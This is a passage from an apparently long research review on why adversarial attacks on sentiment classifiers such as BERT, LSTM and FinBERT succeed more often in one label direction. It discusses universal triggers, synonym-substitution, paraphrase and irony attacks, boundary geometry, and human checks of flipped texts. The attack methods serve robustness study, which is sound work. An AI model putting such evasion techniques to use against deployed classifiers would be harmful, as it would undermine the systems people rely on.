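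The slightly shifted threshold explains little of the asymmetry in Song and colleagues' transfer experiment. Their BERT classifier, trained on SST-2, was right on 92.86% of positive reviews and 91.15% of negative ones. Triggers made for the LSTM reduced accuracy by 13.91 points on positive reviews and 51.19 points on negative ones. In the model with two normal distributions, a push strong enough to cause the first drop would reduce accuracy on negative reviews by only about 16 points if it were equally strong in that direction. The threshold therefore accounts for about two points of the 37-point gap. Most of the gap must come from the strength of the particular triggers or from how BERT responds to them.

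A fixed class ratio also can't explain why the LSTM's easier direction reversed when the triggers came from BERT.

No published study appears to have varied only the class ratio of a sentiment training set and then measured attack success in both directions. Such an experiment would settle much of this question. The closest study is *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data and Adversarial Robustness* (Dang, Le and Le, 2024), which used 13 measurements of training sets from nine text collections, including Yelp and Amazon reviews, to predict how often attacks would succeed. For BERT, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in attack success when the new training sets resembled the earlier ones.

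The measurements included the shape of the label distribution, but the most influential ones described the texts' representations and word counts. Dang and colleagues predicted one overall attack success rate for each model. That rate could stay almost the same if a change in class ratio made attacks easier in one direction and harder in the other.

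## How do the position and shape of the decision boundary create a preferred direction?

In the simplest geometric model of the decision boundary, small edits can move a text equally far in both directions, so neither direction is easier to attack. One direction becomes easier if one class lies closer to the boundary, if edits move its texts further, or if the edits available in practice tend to push texts toward one label. In a test on FinBERT, the financial classifier, margin and sensitivity together predicted which sentences were fragile, but the test did not compare the classes.

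### A model of small edits

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari designed their model to explain the GPT-4o paraphrase attack on financial classifiers. It uses two embeddings, functions that turn a text into a list of numbers. The target embedding $e_M(x)$ is the representation inside the classifier under attack. The second embedding, $e_P(x)$, comes from a separate model and measures how much an edit changes the meaning. The attacker may use an altered text $x'$ only if

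$$\lVert e_P(x')-e_P(x)\rVert\le\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the edit budget.

The classifier's final layer is linear. It computes

$$h(x)=w^{\top}e_M(x)+b$$

and answers "positive" when $h(x)$ is at least 0. If $w$ has length 1, the margin is $\gamma(x)=|h(x)|$.

The model represents small rewordings as continuous changes, although real texts change by whole words or phrases. The vector $u$ describes how far the text has moved along each kind of rewording, with $u=0$ for the original. For small $u$, the two embeddings change by about $J_Mu$ and $J_Pu$, where the matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ contain the rates of change. With $B=J_P^{\top}J_P$, the limit on the change in meaning becomes $u^{\top}Bu\le\eta^2$.

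### The flip condition

The edit changes the score by about $a^{\top}u$, with $a=J_M^{\top}w$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest change that the budget allows:

$$|a^{\top}u|\le\sqrt{a^{\top}B^{-1}a}\,\sqrt{u^{\top}Bu}\le\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)},\qquad \Sigma_w(x)=w^{\top}J_MB^{-1}J_M^{\top}w.$$

Here $\Sigma_w(x)$ is the squared sensitivity along the classifier's direction $w$. The attacker can flip the label exactly when the margin is smaller than the largest possible change:

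$$\gamma(x)<\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)}.$$

The formula needs every kind of rewording to register in the second embedding. Otherwise an attacker could move the score at no cost.

Suppose an attacker can substitute synonyms and reorder clauses, and the costs of the two are independent. One unit of substitution changes the score by 3 and costs 1. One unit of reordering changes it by 4 and costs 2. Then $\Sigma_w=3^2/1^2+4^2/2^2=13$, so the sensitivity is $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.6$. With a budget of 0.5, the best mixture moves the score by about 1.8, which is enough to flip a text with a margin of 1.5 but not one with a margin of 2.

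The edits that move the score furthest are

$$u=\pm\,\eta\,\frac{B^{-1}a}{\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)}}.$$

A perturbation of a given size can raise or lower the score by the same amount, 1.8 in this example. A text with a score of +1.5 can fall to −0.3 or rise to +3.3, and a text at −1.5 with the same sensitivity can rise to +0.3.

Requiring the attacker to preserve the true label does not break this symmetry in a linear model. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, derive a similar condition for edits that leave the true score unchanged. If edits are measured by Euclidean distance, the attacker can then use only the component of the classifier's direction perpendicular to the true one. If the two directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, that component has length 0.6. The attacker can therefore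 move the score only 60% as far, but equally far in both directions.

### Where an asymmetry can come from

The symmetry applies to one text at a time. Positive texts can still be easier or harder to flip than negative ones, because the two classes may differ in margin. For example, the threshold shift from class imbalance enlarges the margins of one class and shrinks those of the other.

The classes may also differ in sensitivity. How quickly a neural network's score changes as the input changes varies from text to text, so the same budget might move the score of a typical negative review further than that of a typical positive one, even if both start at the same distance from the boundary.

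The available edits can also favor one direction. A real attacker has a finite list of candidates, not every small $u$ and its opposite. Suppose a text has only four paraphrases, which change its score by −0.6, −0.3, +0.2 and +1.8. If the text starts at −1.5, the last paraphrase flips its label, but if it starts at +1.5, none of them does.

Finally, the network's score may change nonlinearly with the size of an edit. If an edit of size $t$ changes the score by $3t+2t^2$ instead of $3t$, an attacker who can choose any $t$ from −0.5 to 0.5 can raise the score by 2.0 but lower it by only 1.0. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the error of the linear approximation grows at most with the square of the budget when the budget is small, so the symmetry is most reliable for very small edits.

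### Flip rates by class

Dividing a text's margin by its sensitivity gives the smallest budget at which the linear model predicts a flip:

$$Z(x)=\frac{\gamma(x)}{\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)}}.$$

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define an attackability curve, the share of all texts with $Z(x)<\eta$. Their result also applies within a single class. For texts with true label $y$ that the classifier $F$ labels correctly, the curve is

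$$A_y(\eta)=P\big[Z(X)<\eta\,\big|\,Y=y,\ F(X)=y\big].$$

They do not report this class-conditional version, which applies their result. It predicts the class-conditional attack success rate, and the difference $A_{\text{pos}}(\eta)-A_{\text{neg}}(\eta)$ predicts the directional asymmetry.

In the example below, the two classes are the same size. The margins in each class are spread evenly from 0 to the maximum shown, and the budget is 0.5. Positive texts come before the slash and negative texts after it.

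| Case | Largest margin | Sensitivity | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical classes | 8 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 25% / 25% |
| Negative texts closer to the boundary | 8 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 25% / 50% |
| Positive texts more sensitive | 8 / 8 | 8 / 4 | 50% / 25% |
| Both differences at once | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 50% / 50% |

In the last row, the difference in margins alone would make negative texts easier to flip, but the difference in sensitivities cancels this out.

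The preferred direction can also depend on the budget. Suppose both classes have a sensitivity of 4 and an average margin of 4, but positive margins are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and negative ones only from 3 to 5. A budget of 0.5 flips 25% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones. A budget of 1.5 flips 75% of the positive texts and all of the negative ones.

### The test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the model on FinBERT with 200 sentences from Financial PhraseBank on which all annotators agreed. They kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. The second embedding was Sentence-BERT, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

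FinBERT has three labels, so each sentence's margin was measured as the gap between the score of the correct label and that of the highest-scoring other label. Flips from "positive" to "neutral" and from "neutral" to "positive" use the same $w$ with the sign reversed. But flips to "neutral" from "positive" and from "negative" each use a different $w$, so FinBERT could be more sensitive to one than to the other.

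The researchers estimated sensitivity in two ways. One was to replace each word with a continuously variable blend of vocabulary entries. The other was to compare real paraphrases from the GPT-4o attack, with a median of 35 per sentence across 185 sentences.

$Z$ ranked the sentences well. When one sentence could be flipped by a real paraphrase within a typical budget and another could not, $Z$ was lower for the first about 91% of the time. The rank correlation between $Z$ and the distance of the closest label-flipping paraphrase was 0.58. The paper reports that correlation for 184 sentences, which is hard to reconcile with a search that flipped only 39% of 185 sentences, or about 72.

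$Z$ was much worse at predicting how many sentences would flip. At the largest budget, the linear model predicted that about 97% could flip, but real paraphrases flipped only 39%. One reason is that few paraphrases moved towards the boundary. Along the most effective direction, the largest gap between neighbouring candidates was typically 83% of the budget. The linear model also overstated the effect of large edits. In the blended texts, it tracked the true change in score only up to a budget of about 0.03, while every real paraphrase was at least about 0.25 from its original. Real paraphrases therefore lie well outside the range where the symmetry result is reliable.

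The test also showed that a representation can change a lot while moving little toward the decision boundary. The squared movement in the most stretched direction was typically about 30 times $\Sigma_w$, the squared movement along the classifier's direction, with real paraphrases and about 110 times with blended words. The representation could therefore move roughly 5 to 11 times as far in its most stretched direction as along the classifier's. The GPT-4o attack ranks paraphrases by overall movement, so some of its highest-ranked paraphrases may barely approach the boundary.

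None of these results separates positive, neutral and negative sentences, so they do not show whether FinBERT's geometry favours one direction. The sample is probably also too small to detect any but a very large asymmetry. If it had the same mix of labels as its source, it contained about 48 positive and 25 negative sentences, and the paper's formula would give a 95% confidence band of about ±20 points for the positive curve and ±27 points for the negative one.

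### Classes of equal size but unequal spread

Two equally frequent classes can still differ in robustness if one is more varied than the other. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) study two normally distributed classes of equal size, one with a larger standard deviation. They prove that the linear classifier with the fewest total errors makes more errors on the wider class than on the narrower one. In their model, adversarial training moves the boundary towards the wider class, which increases errors on that class and reduces them on the narrower one.

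Their theorems compare errors on unaltered examples. To find the flip rates, suppose negative texts have scores with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and positive texts have scores with mean +2 and standard deviation 2. The attacker can move any score by 0.5. The table shows the results for three boundaries: the one with the fewest errors, the one from adversarial training against edits of 0.5, and the one that gives both classes equal clean accuracy.

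| | Fewest errors | Adversarial training | Equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.67 |
| Positive texts correct before attack | 87.9% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| Positive texts flipped | 6.6% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| Negative texts correct before attack | 95.2% | 97.2% | 90.9% |
| Negative texts flipped | 7.8% | 5.2% | 12.2% |

With the first boundary, negative texts are slightly easier to flip, even though the classifier is more accurate on them. Negative texts form a tight cluster, so the number of them rises steeply just behind the boundary. Adversarial training reverses the preferred direction without changing the data or the class sizes.

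Equal accuracy before an attack does not guarantee equal robustness. In the last column, the two classes are equally accurate, but negative texts are more than twice as easy to flip. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) analyses a similar pair of classes and concludes that fairness and robustness move the boundary in opposite directions. In this example, fairness moves it to −0.67 and robustness moves it to −0.08, on either side of −0.34.

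*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) calls the unequal-spread result a toy example because it depends on particular choices of means, variances and permitted edits. The paper's own analysis gives both classes the same spread and varies how common each class is.

Image experiments confirm that classes of equal size can differ greatly under attack. On the balanced version of CIFAR-10, Xu, Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly labelled 93% of cars and 65% of cats. Their attack cut these figures to 67% and 17%, so it flipped about 28% of the correctly labelled cars and 74% of the correctly labelled cats. The same attack succeeded completely on every class against networks with ordinary training, and this would hide any difference between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) did find differences between classes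 in normally trained networks, and that adversarial training tends to widen them.

Shah and colleagues also found that cars were the most robust class in 10 of their 17 CIFAR-10 models, and that models with better overall robustness tended to have larger gaps in robustness between classes. They suggest that the data causes these gaps more than the training does. But every model they tested was trained to resist attacks, so their comparison can't rule out an effect of that training. Cats may also be easy to flip because they look like dogs, so unequal spread is only one possible explanation.

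The theory does not predict which sentiment class should be wider. Complaints might be more varied than praise in one dataset and less varied in another. The relevant spread is also in the classifier's representation, and training can change it.

### Why do so many images end up with the same label?

A universal perturbation, the image counterpart of a universal trigger, is a faint pattern that changes a classifier's label for many different images when added to them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found patterns that changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. For one network, they charted the label that most images of each class moved to. The classes formed separate groups, and most classes in a group moved to the same "dominant" label, although the search for the pattern did not aim for any particular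 label.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, attacked nine networks trained to choose among a thousand labels. After the attack, the most common label covered between 35% and 93% of the images, compared with 0.1% before.

With two labels and a linear classifier, a fixed perturbation moves every score by the same amount, so all the flips it causes end in the same label. Lowering every score by 2, for example, flips every positive example with a margin below 2 to "negative" and flips no negative examples. Raising the scores flips examples only to "positive". A search that maximises the total number of flips will choose whichever direction flips more examples. If the classes are equally large, and an attacker can flip either 51% of positive examples or 49% of negative ones, the search will lower the scores. The flip share for "negative" is then 100%, although the class-conditional flip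 rates differ by only two points. A dominant label is therefore weak evidence of a large directional asymmetry.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesize that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. They did test why one pattern works on so many images, and found that the shortest routes to the boundary from different images lie mostly in a small set of shared directions. A random pattern changed 10% of labels, a random mixture of the 100 main shared directions changed 38%, and the pattern from their search changed 85%.

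Ye and colleagues link the effect to neural collapse, in which a network late in training tends to give all images of one class nearly the same representation. A pattern that causes a few images of a class to be misclassified should then do the same to most of the others. In line with this, building the pattern from one image per class instead of fifty weakened the attack on six networks by less than one percentage point.

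They also found that the dominant label was always the one the network gave to the pattern alone, without an image. For one network that label was "brain coral", and 94% of images moved to it when they chose it as the target, compared with 73% to 84% for ten randomly chosen labels. The dominant label was therefore also an easier target, but by much less than its share of untargeted flips would suggest. Three of the nine networks had "brain coral" as their dominant label, and each of the other six had a different one.

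Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, conclude instead that a universal perturbation contains features of a class, and that the image acts as background noise. They compared a network's scores for an image, for a perturbation and for the two combined. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the combined scores closely followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the image. The effect was weaker for untargeted universal perturbations. Perturbations made for a single image formed recognisable features only in combination with that image.

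The boundary's curvature may matter too. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary curves towards many inputs along the same directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) follows such directions in several image networks. In one of them, adding or subtracting a certain pattern made the network classify most images as "frog". In a linear model, subtracting the pattern would have the opposite effect to adding it, so the asymmetry in favour of "frog" comes from the shape of the boundary and not only from its position.

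These explanations are compatible. A pattern could contain features of a class, exploit a curved boundary and work on many images because their representations have collapsed together. None of the explanations implies that all classes are equally easy to attack, and *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that success rates varied widely with the images' original class.

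### What carries over to text

Margin, sensitivity and spread all describe a classifier's internal representations, so they apply to text as directly as to images, and a researcher can calculate them separately for positive and negative reviews. The results on universal perturbations apply less well to text, because an attacker can subtract a pattern from an image but not a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" from a review. There may be no phrase with exactly the opposite effect, so the symmetry of the linear model does not extend to triggers.

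A trigger also doesn't move every score by the same amount, because a network's response to the added words depends on the rest of the review. Zhang, Benz and colleagues' account of images as background noise best fits a trigger whose words affect the score more than the review does. It fits synonym attacks less well, which choose different replacements for each text.

Text attacks may depend more on the details of a single classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) made adversarial texts by replacing words and tested them on classifiers whose word vectors had different numbers of dimensions. The texts were very effective only against classifiers with the same number of dimensions as the one they were made for. If attacks do depend on such details, the preferred direction may also change when a developer retrains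 the classifier with different vectors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute part of the vulnerability to the fact that examples in high-dimensional spaces tend to lie near the boundary, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this is a cause.

The boundary's geometry is harder to infer from a text attack because the choice of edits is limited. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that the number of random paraphrases needed to cover all small edits grows exponentially with the number of independent kinds of rewording. Ten kinds with ten steps along each would give ten billion combinations. An attacker who knows the most effective direction would need only ten candidates to search along it, if suitable sentences existed. With a few dozen paraphrases per text, one class might look more robust only because the paraphrase generator rarely produced edits that moved that class's texts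 towards the boundary.

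## Do the words of praise and complaint themselves make one direction easier?

People use positive words more often than negative ones, and they often complain through negation or irony, so an attacker has different wording to edit in praise than in complaint. Researchers have measured these differences in ordinary text, but not how much they help an attack in either direction. Some edits also change a review's sentiment for human readers, and if that happens more often in one direction, it inflates that direction's success rate.

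### Which words do people use more?

Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, examined people's ratings of over 10,000 of the most frequent English words and found a clear positive bias. The bias hardly depended on how common a word was. Dodds, Clark and Desu (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, found the same bias in 100,000 words from 24 collections of text in ten languages.

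Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, found no such bias in three established lists of emotional words, in English, German and Spanish. But people use the positive words on those lists more often, so a sample of the most frequent words will contain more positive ones. This may explain part of the disagreement. They also found that negative words carry more information, which roughly means that they are harder to predict.

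Sentiment dictionaries can still list more negative words than positive ones, as Malo and colleagues' financial dictionary does. Both findings can be true if a language has many negative words and people use each of them rarely.

Even complaints contain many positive words. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) counted words from two standard lists in samples of positive and negative reviews, usually 5,000 of each per dataset. Negative reviews contained more positive words than negative words in every dataset, although the difference was not statistically significant in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Negation was more common in negative reviews, and it often applied to a positive word, as in "not good".

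### How the same vocabulary could favour either label

Suppose "good" appears in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, while "awful" appears in 1% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. In a naive Bayes classifier, each "good" multiplies the odds of "positive" by 1.5, and each "awful" multiplies the odds of "negative" by 10. One "awful" therefore outweighs five uses of "good" (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6) but not six (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4).

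An attacker who adds words can flip this classifier to "negative" more easily than to "positive", since one "awful" flips a review that contains "good" five times. The reverse is true for an attacker who replaces words. Replacing "awful" with a neutral word flips a complaint that contains "awful" once and "good" once, but a review with five uses of "good" stays positive even after the attacker replaces four of them.

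The numbers in this example are invented, and none of the language studies tested an attack on a classifier. The example implies that "negative" has an advantage when words are added, but the trigger experiments that allowed sentiment words do not consistently show one.

### Why "not good" and "not bad" are not mirror images

"Not good" usually means bad, but "not bad" can mean anything from acceptable to very good. A classifier that only adds up word scores cannot handle this pair of phrases, just as it cannot handle sentences about shrinking losses in financial news. If "good" scores +1 and "bad" −1, "not" would have to score below −1 to make "not good" negative and above +1 to make "not bad" positive. Training will probably give "not" a negative score because negation is more common in negative reviews, and the table uses −1.5.

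| Phrase | What a reader understands | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | Praise | +1.0 |
| "not bad" | Usually mild praise | −2.5 |
| "bad" | Criticism | −1.0 |
| "not good" | Criticism | −0.5 |

Rewording "good" as "not bad" flips this classifier to "negative", while rewording "bad" as "not good" leaves the label unchanged. But if unknown words score 0, misspelling "not good" as "nto good" raises the score to +1 and flips a complaint to "positive". Negation could therefore make either direction easier, depending on the edit.

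The effect should be weaker in neural networks, but how much weaker is unknown because the attack studies do not report results for negated phrases separately.

### Praise that means the opposite

Irony works as an attack mainly on negative texts, because people often criticise by saying something positive that the context contradicts. *IAE* (Yi and Huang, 2024) uses this to attack Chinese sentiment classifiers. In one of its examples, a "terrible" goalkeeper who let in six goals becomes a "talented" one. A reader still sees the criticism because of the six goals.

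The attack finds a noun and the word that evaluates it. It then searches a table of 114,383 noun-adjective pairs for positive words that normally go with that noun, because a simple antonym may not fit. In Chinese, as in English, the opposite of "disgusting" can be "delicious", which is the wrong word for a man who spits in public, so the attack uses "elegant". A language model picks the most probable version of the sentence. Finally, the attack adds a general positive remark, such as "It is really praiseworthy", choosing one that fools a substitute classifier trained for the purpose.

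Yi and Huang tested the attack on 500 negative reviews from Meituan, a Chinese takeaway platform, and 500 from Amazon. On the Meituan reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 37.0%. Yi and Huang give its starting accuracy as 93.4% in one place and 89.8% in another, but accuracy fell by about 60% in relative terms either way. Attacks that swapped in similar-looking or similar-sounding characters never reduced accuracy below 84.6%.

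Human readers still saw the original sentiment in most of these flips. Four students, with a fifth person to break ties, identified the true sentiment of 86 out of 100 altered Meituan reviews and 84 out of 100 altered Amazon reviews. For unaltered reviews, the figures were 91 and 90.

The method can fail when the text gives no reason to doubt the praise. For example, one reviewer called the food unpalatable and recommended going elsewhere. Changing "unpalatable" to "delicious" removes the complaint instead of making it ironic. Yi and Huang attribute 38 of 100 sampled failures to this kind of weak connection with the context.

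This is the clearest case of an attack that the language itself makes possible in one direction, from negative to positive. It does not show that this direction is easier overall, because Yi and Huang tested no positive reviews and other methods may work better on praise. Adding a whole sentence is also a larger edit than most word-substitution attacks allow.

### When an edit really changes the sentiment

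Replacing a word with a near-synonym can weaken an opinion without reversing it. "Good" might become "tolerable", an example in *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), and "dreadful" might become "mediocre". Many readers would no longer take "tolerable" as a recommendation, but "mediocre" still sounds like a complaint. If readers treat faint praise as criticism, weakening words will change the real sentiment of positive reviews more often than that of negative ones, which will inflate the success rate of positive-to-negative attacks.

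To correct for this, let $v_A$ be the share of successful flips from class A that keep the original sentiment for human readers. The rate of valid flips is then

$$r_A^{\text{valid}}=r_A\,v_A.$$

Suppose an attack flips the classifier's label on 60% of the texts in each class, but readers still see the original sentiment in only 60% of the flipped positive texts, compared with 90% of the flipped negative ones. The valid success rates are then 36% for positive texts and 54% for negative texts, so negative texts are easier to flip even though the raw rates are equal.

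Edits can strengthen an opinion too. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". BERT switched from 84% confidence in "negative" to 99.8% in "positive". Replacing "hardly" removes the criticism, so a reader might well agree with the new label.

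Many substitutes are not synonyms of the original word as the sentence uses it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news articles. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the word in its intended sense, and 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "commend" would fit, but a synonym list also offers "urge".

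Chiang and Lee also checked the 30 nearest words that TextFooler considers for each original word before filtering. Each set of 30 contained, on average, only 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. The study counted only synonyms listed in WordNet, a dictionary database, so some of the other words may still be acceptable to a reader. BERT's candidates occasionally included antonyms, because words with opposite meanings often fit the same gap in a sentence. These results come from news topics and do not show whether praise or criticism changes more.

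### An attack that changed direction

The most direct evidence on whether one direction is easier comes from Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*. They trained a network to rewrite short Yelp reviews so that an LSTM classifier would mislabel them. The dataset had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the classifier was 96.8% accurate on unaltered text.

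They tried several versions of the attack. A "balanced" version concentrated on whichever class it was attacking less successfully. Another used a softer target, such as a 60% probability for the wrong label instead of 100%. A third combined the softer target with word vectors that keep antonyms far apart, which makes the network less likely to replace a word with its opposite. The last version also copied most of the original words. Two annotators then judged the sentiment of a small sample from each version except the first.

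| Version | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews | Original sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.8% | 28.4% | Not reported |
| Balanced | 72.3% | 78.8% | 12% |
| Softer target | 77.8% | 70.4% | 46% |
| Softer target, antonyms apart | 66.5% | 86.7% | 64% |
| Same, with copying | 70.9% | 83.8% | 68% |

Nearly all of the basic attack's successes changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. Xu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that the easiest strategy for the network to learn was to insert words of one sentiment into every review, even though this works in only one direction. That would also explain why accuracy on positive reviews was so high, since extra praise makes a positive review easier to classify. If they are right, the attack's direction reflects its training as much as any weakness in the classifier, and another training run might have produced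 the opposite direction.

With the softer target alone, negative reviews were still easier to flip. Adding the new word vectors made positive reviews easier to flip instead. Assuming clean accuracy was about 97% on both classes, the success rate was then about 31% on positive reviews and 11% on negative ones. Class imbalance can't explain the reversal, because the reviews and the classifier stayed the same.

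The result fits the idea that praise is easier to weaken than criticism when an attack can't use antonyms. But each row describes one trained network, and the researchers tuned every version to roughly the same overall accuracy, so chance or tuning may have contributed. They also didn't report how often reviews kept their original sentiment in each direction. If the attack changed the actual sentiment mostly in positive reviews, the asymmetry among valid flips would be smaller or even reversed.

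In *Elephant in the Room*, the same team had asked people to judge 25 flips in each direction for every method and setting, but combined the two directions in the results. They concluded that the attacks partly "cheat" by changing the sentiment itself, especially in short Yelp reviews. With 25 examples per direction, only a difference between directions of about 25 percentage points or more could be distinguished from chance. Pooling the 300 examples from all three attacks and both settings would lower that threshold to about 10 points.

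### How much do stricter rules reduce success?

Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each example on a scale from 1 to 5 for whether the edit preserved the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the 4 that the researchers considered the minimum for a valid example. They then required both the substitutes and the whole sentence to stay closer in meaning to the originals, with a much stricter limit for the substitutes, and added a grammar checker.

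Stricter limits cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, and from 86.6% to 10.6% on single sentences from film reviews. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the attack flipped 74.6% of the Yelp reviews.

Strict limits also block edits that preserve the sentiment, so these drops of more than 70 points do not mean that 70% of the original flips were invalid. For example, the limits blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly affects the verdict.

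Morris and colleagues do not report attack success separately for positive and negative texts, but they list ten randomly chosen attempts, seven on texts that BERT labelled positive and three on texts it labelled negative. TextFooler flipped six of the seven positive texts and all three negative ones. The stricter attack flipped none of the positive texts and one negative text, which BERT had labelled with only 60.8% confidence. Ten examples are far too few to show an asymmetry between the two directions.

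People face a similar trade-off when they choose the words themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 43 participants replaced individual words in IMDb reviews while watching how a RoBERTa classifier responded. They made it misclassify 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but only 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

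A separate group rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the participants' successful flips under the stricter rules had kept the original sentiment, so valid flips made up at most about 28% of all attempts (49% × 58%). The analysis left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. These could easily include weakened praise or criticism, so the true share may be lower than 58%. This study does not separate the two directions either.

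### What do readers see in the altered texts?

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger check in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants and nine attacks on film and Yelp reviews. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered texts. So they disagreed with the original label about 11% of the time without any attack, and the edits added another 17 points.

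Four of the attacks also appear in the 2021 comparison. The table shows how often readers still saw the original sentiment after a successful flip.

| Attack | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 2021 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic search | 84.2% | 86% |
| Particle swarm search | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | 55.4% | 82% |

Text length may explain some of the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, while the other study used full reviews, which contain more evidence of the writer's opinion. In one of those reviews, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", yet readers still rated the review as very negative. The two studies also combined their ratings differently.

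TextFooler kept the sentiment fairly well in both studies, although Morris and colleagues' raters doubted that it preserved meaning. An edit can garble a reviewer's comments on the plot without hiding whether they liked the film. Real changes of sentiment are therefore unlikely to explain a large asymmetry in TextFooler's results, but they could explain one in BAE's. If half of BAE's flips came from each class, its 55.4% could be an average of 88.8% in one direction and 22% in the other.

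Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report the split, but they published their texts and the participants' answers, so other researchers could calculate it.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked people to rate how likely it was that a computer had altered a film review, from 1 (very confident it had not) to 5 (very confident it had). Altered reviews averaged 2.42 and originals 2.05, so readers were only slightly more suspicious of the altered ones. The ratings don't measure whether an edit changed the opinion in the review, which even a natural-sounding edit can do.

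Language models can check sentiment more cheaply, as in Lan and colleagues' 2026 test, but such checks need human validation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined model judges in a different setting, where attacks were meant to elicit harmful answers from chatbots. Compared with 6,442 human-verified samples, the judges substantially overestimated how often the attacks succeeded.

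## How can the causes be separated and the asymmetry reduced?

A researcher can find out why an attack favours one label by training copies of a classifier that differ in only one respect and attacking each copy in both directions. Nobody seems to have run the full set of these comparisons on a sentiment classifier. Researchers have studied remedies more closely, but most move the decision boundary towards one class, which makes attacks harder in one direction and easier in the other.

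### A controlled experiment

IMDb is a good starting point because it has plenty of reviews with each label. A researcher can train three versions of the classifier, each on 15,000 reviews, with 20%, 50% and 80% positive reviews respectively. Each version needs several training runs, since chance differences between runs could look like an effect of the class ratio. With 1,000 correctly labelled test reviews per class, the margin of error on the gap between the two classes' attack success rates is at most about 4.4 points.

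The experiment needs at least three attacks: one that misspells words, one that substitutes synonyms and one that adds a universal trigger. Misspelling rarely changes the opinion a text expresses. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) checked 50 misspelled film reviews that had fooled a classifier and found that human readers still saw the original sentiment in 48 of them.

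The other changes don't require a different class ratio. The researcher can move the threshold, replace the "unknown" or mask token with a neutral word, and search for triggers twice on the same classifier, first with sentiment words banned and then with them allowed. The last test compares only pairs of positive and negative reviews with the same margin. The table shows, for each explanation, what should happen to the gap between the two success rates if that explanation is the main cause.

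| Change | Class imbalance | Default label | Attacker's permitted words | Unequal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on 20%, 50% and 80% positive | No gap at 50%, opposite gaps at 20% and 80% | Gap follows each version's default label | Gap at 50% that differs between attacks | Similar gap at 50% for all attacks |
| Set the threshold for equal clean accuracy | Gap closes for all attacks | Gap can remain for misspelling | Gap remains for some attacks | Gap remains |
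| Replace "unknown" with a neutral word | No change | Misspelling gap shrinks or reverses | No change | Little change |
| Ban sentiment words, then allow them | Same direction | Same direction | Trigger gap changes size or reverses | Same direction |
| Match reviews by margin | Gap closes | Gap remains for misspelling | Gap remains and differs between attacks | Gap remains for all attacks |

If the gap closes after matching, the cause could be anything that places one class nearer the decision boundary, including unequal spread. The last test should therefore be interpreted together with the first.

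Pruthi and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the third test. They put a spelling corrector in front of an LSTM with a fixed vocabulary. When the corrector failed to recognise a word, it either passed the word on, so that the LSTM treated it as "unknown", or replaced it with "a", which is about equally common in both classes. Accuracy under a one-letter attack was 63.2% either way, and under a two-letter attack it was 52.4% with "unknown" and 54.0% with "a". These figures combine the two classes, so they would hardly have changed if "a" had made positive reviews ten points more robust and negative ones ten points less.

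### Telling two explanations apart

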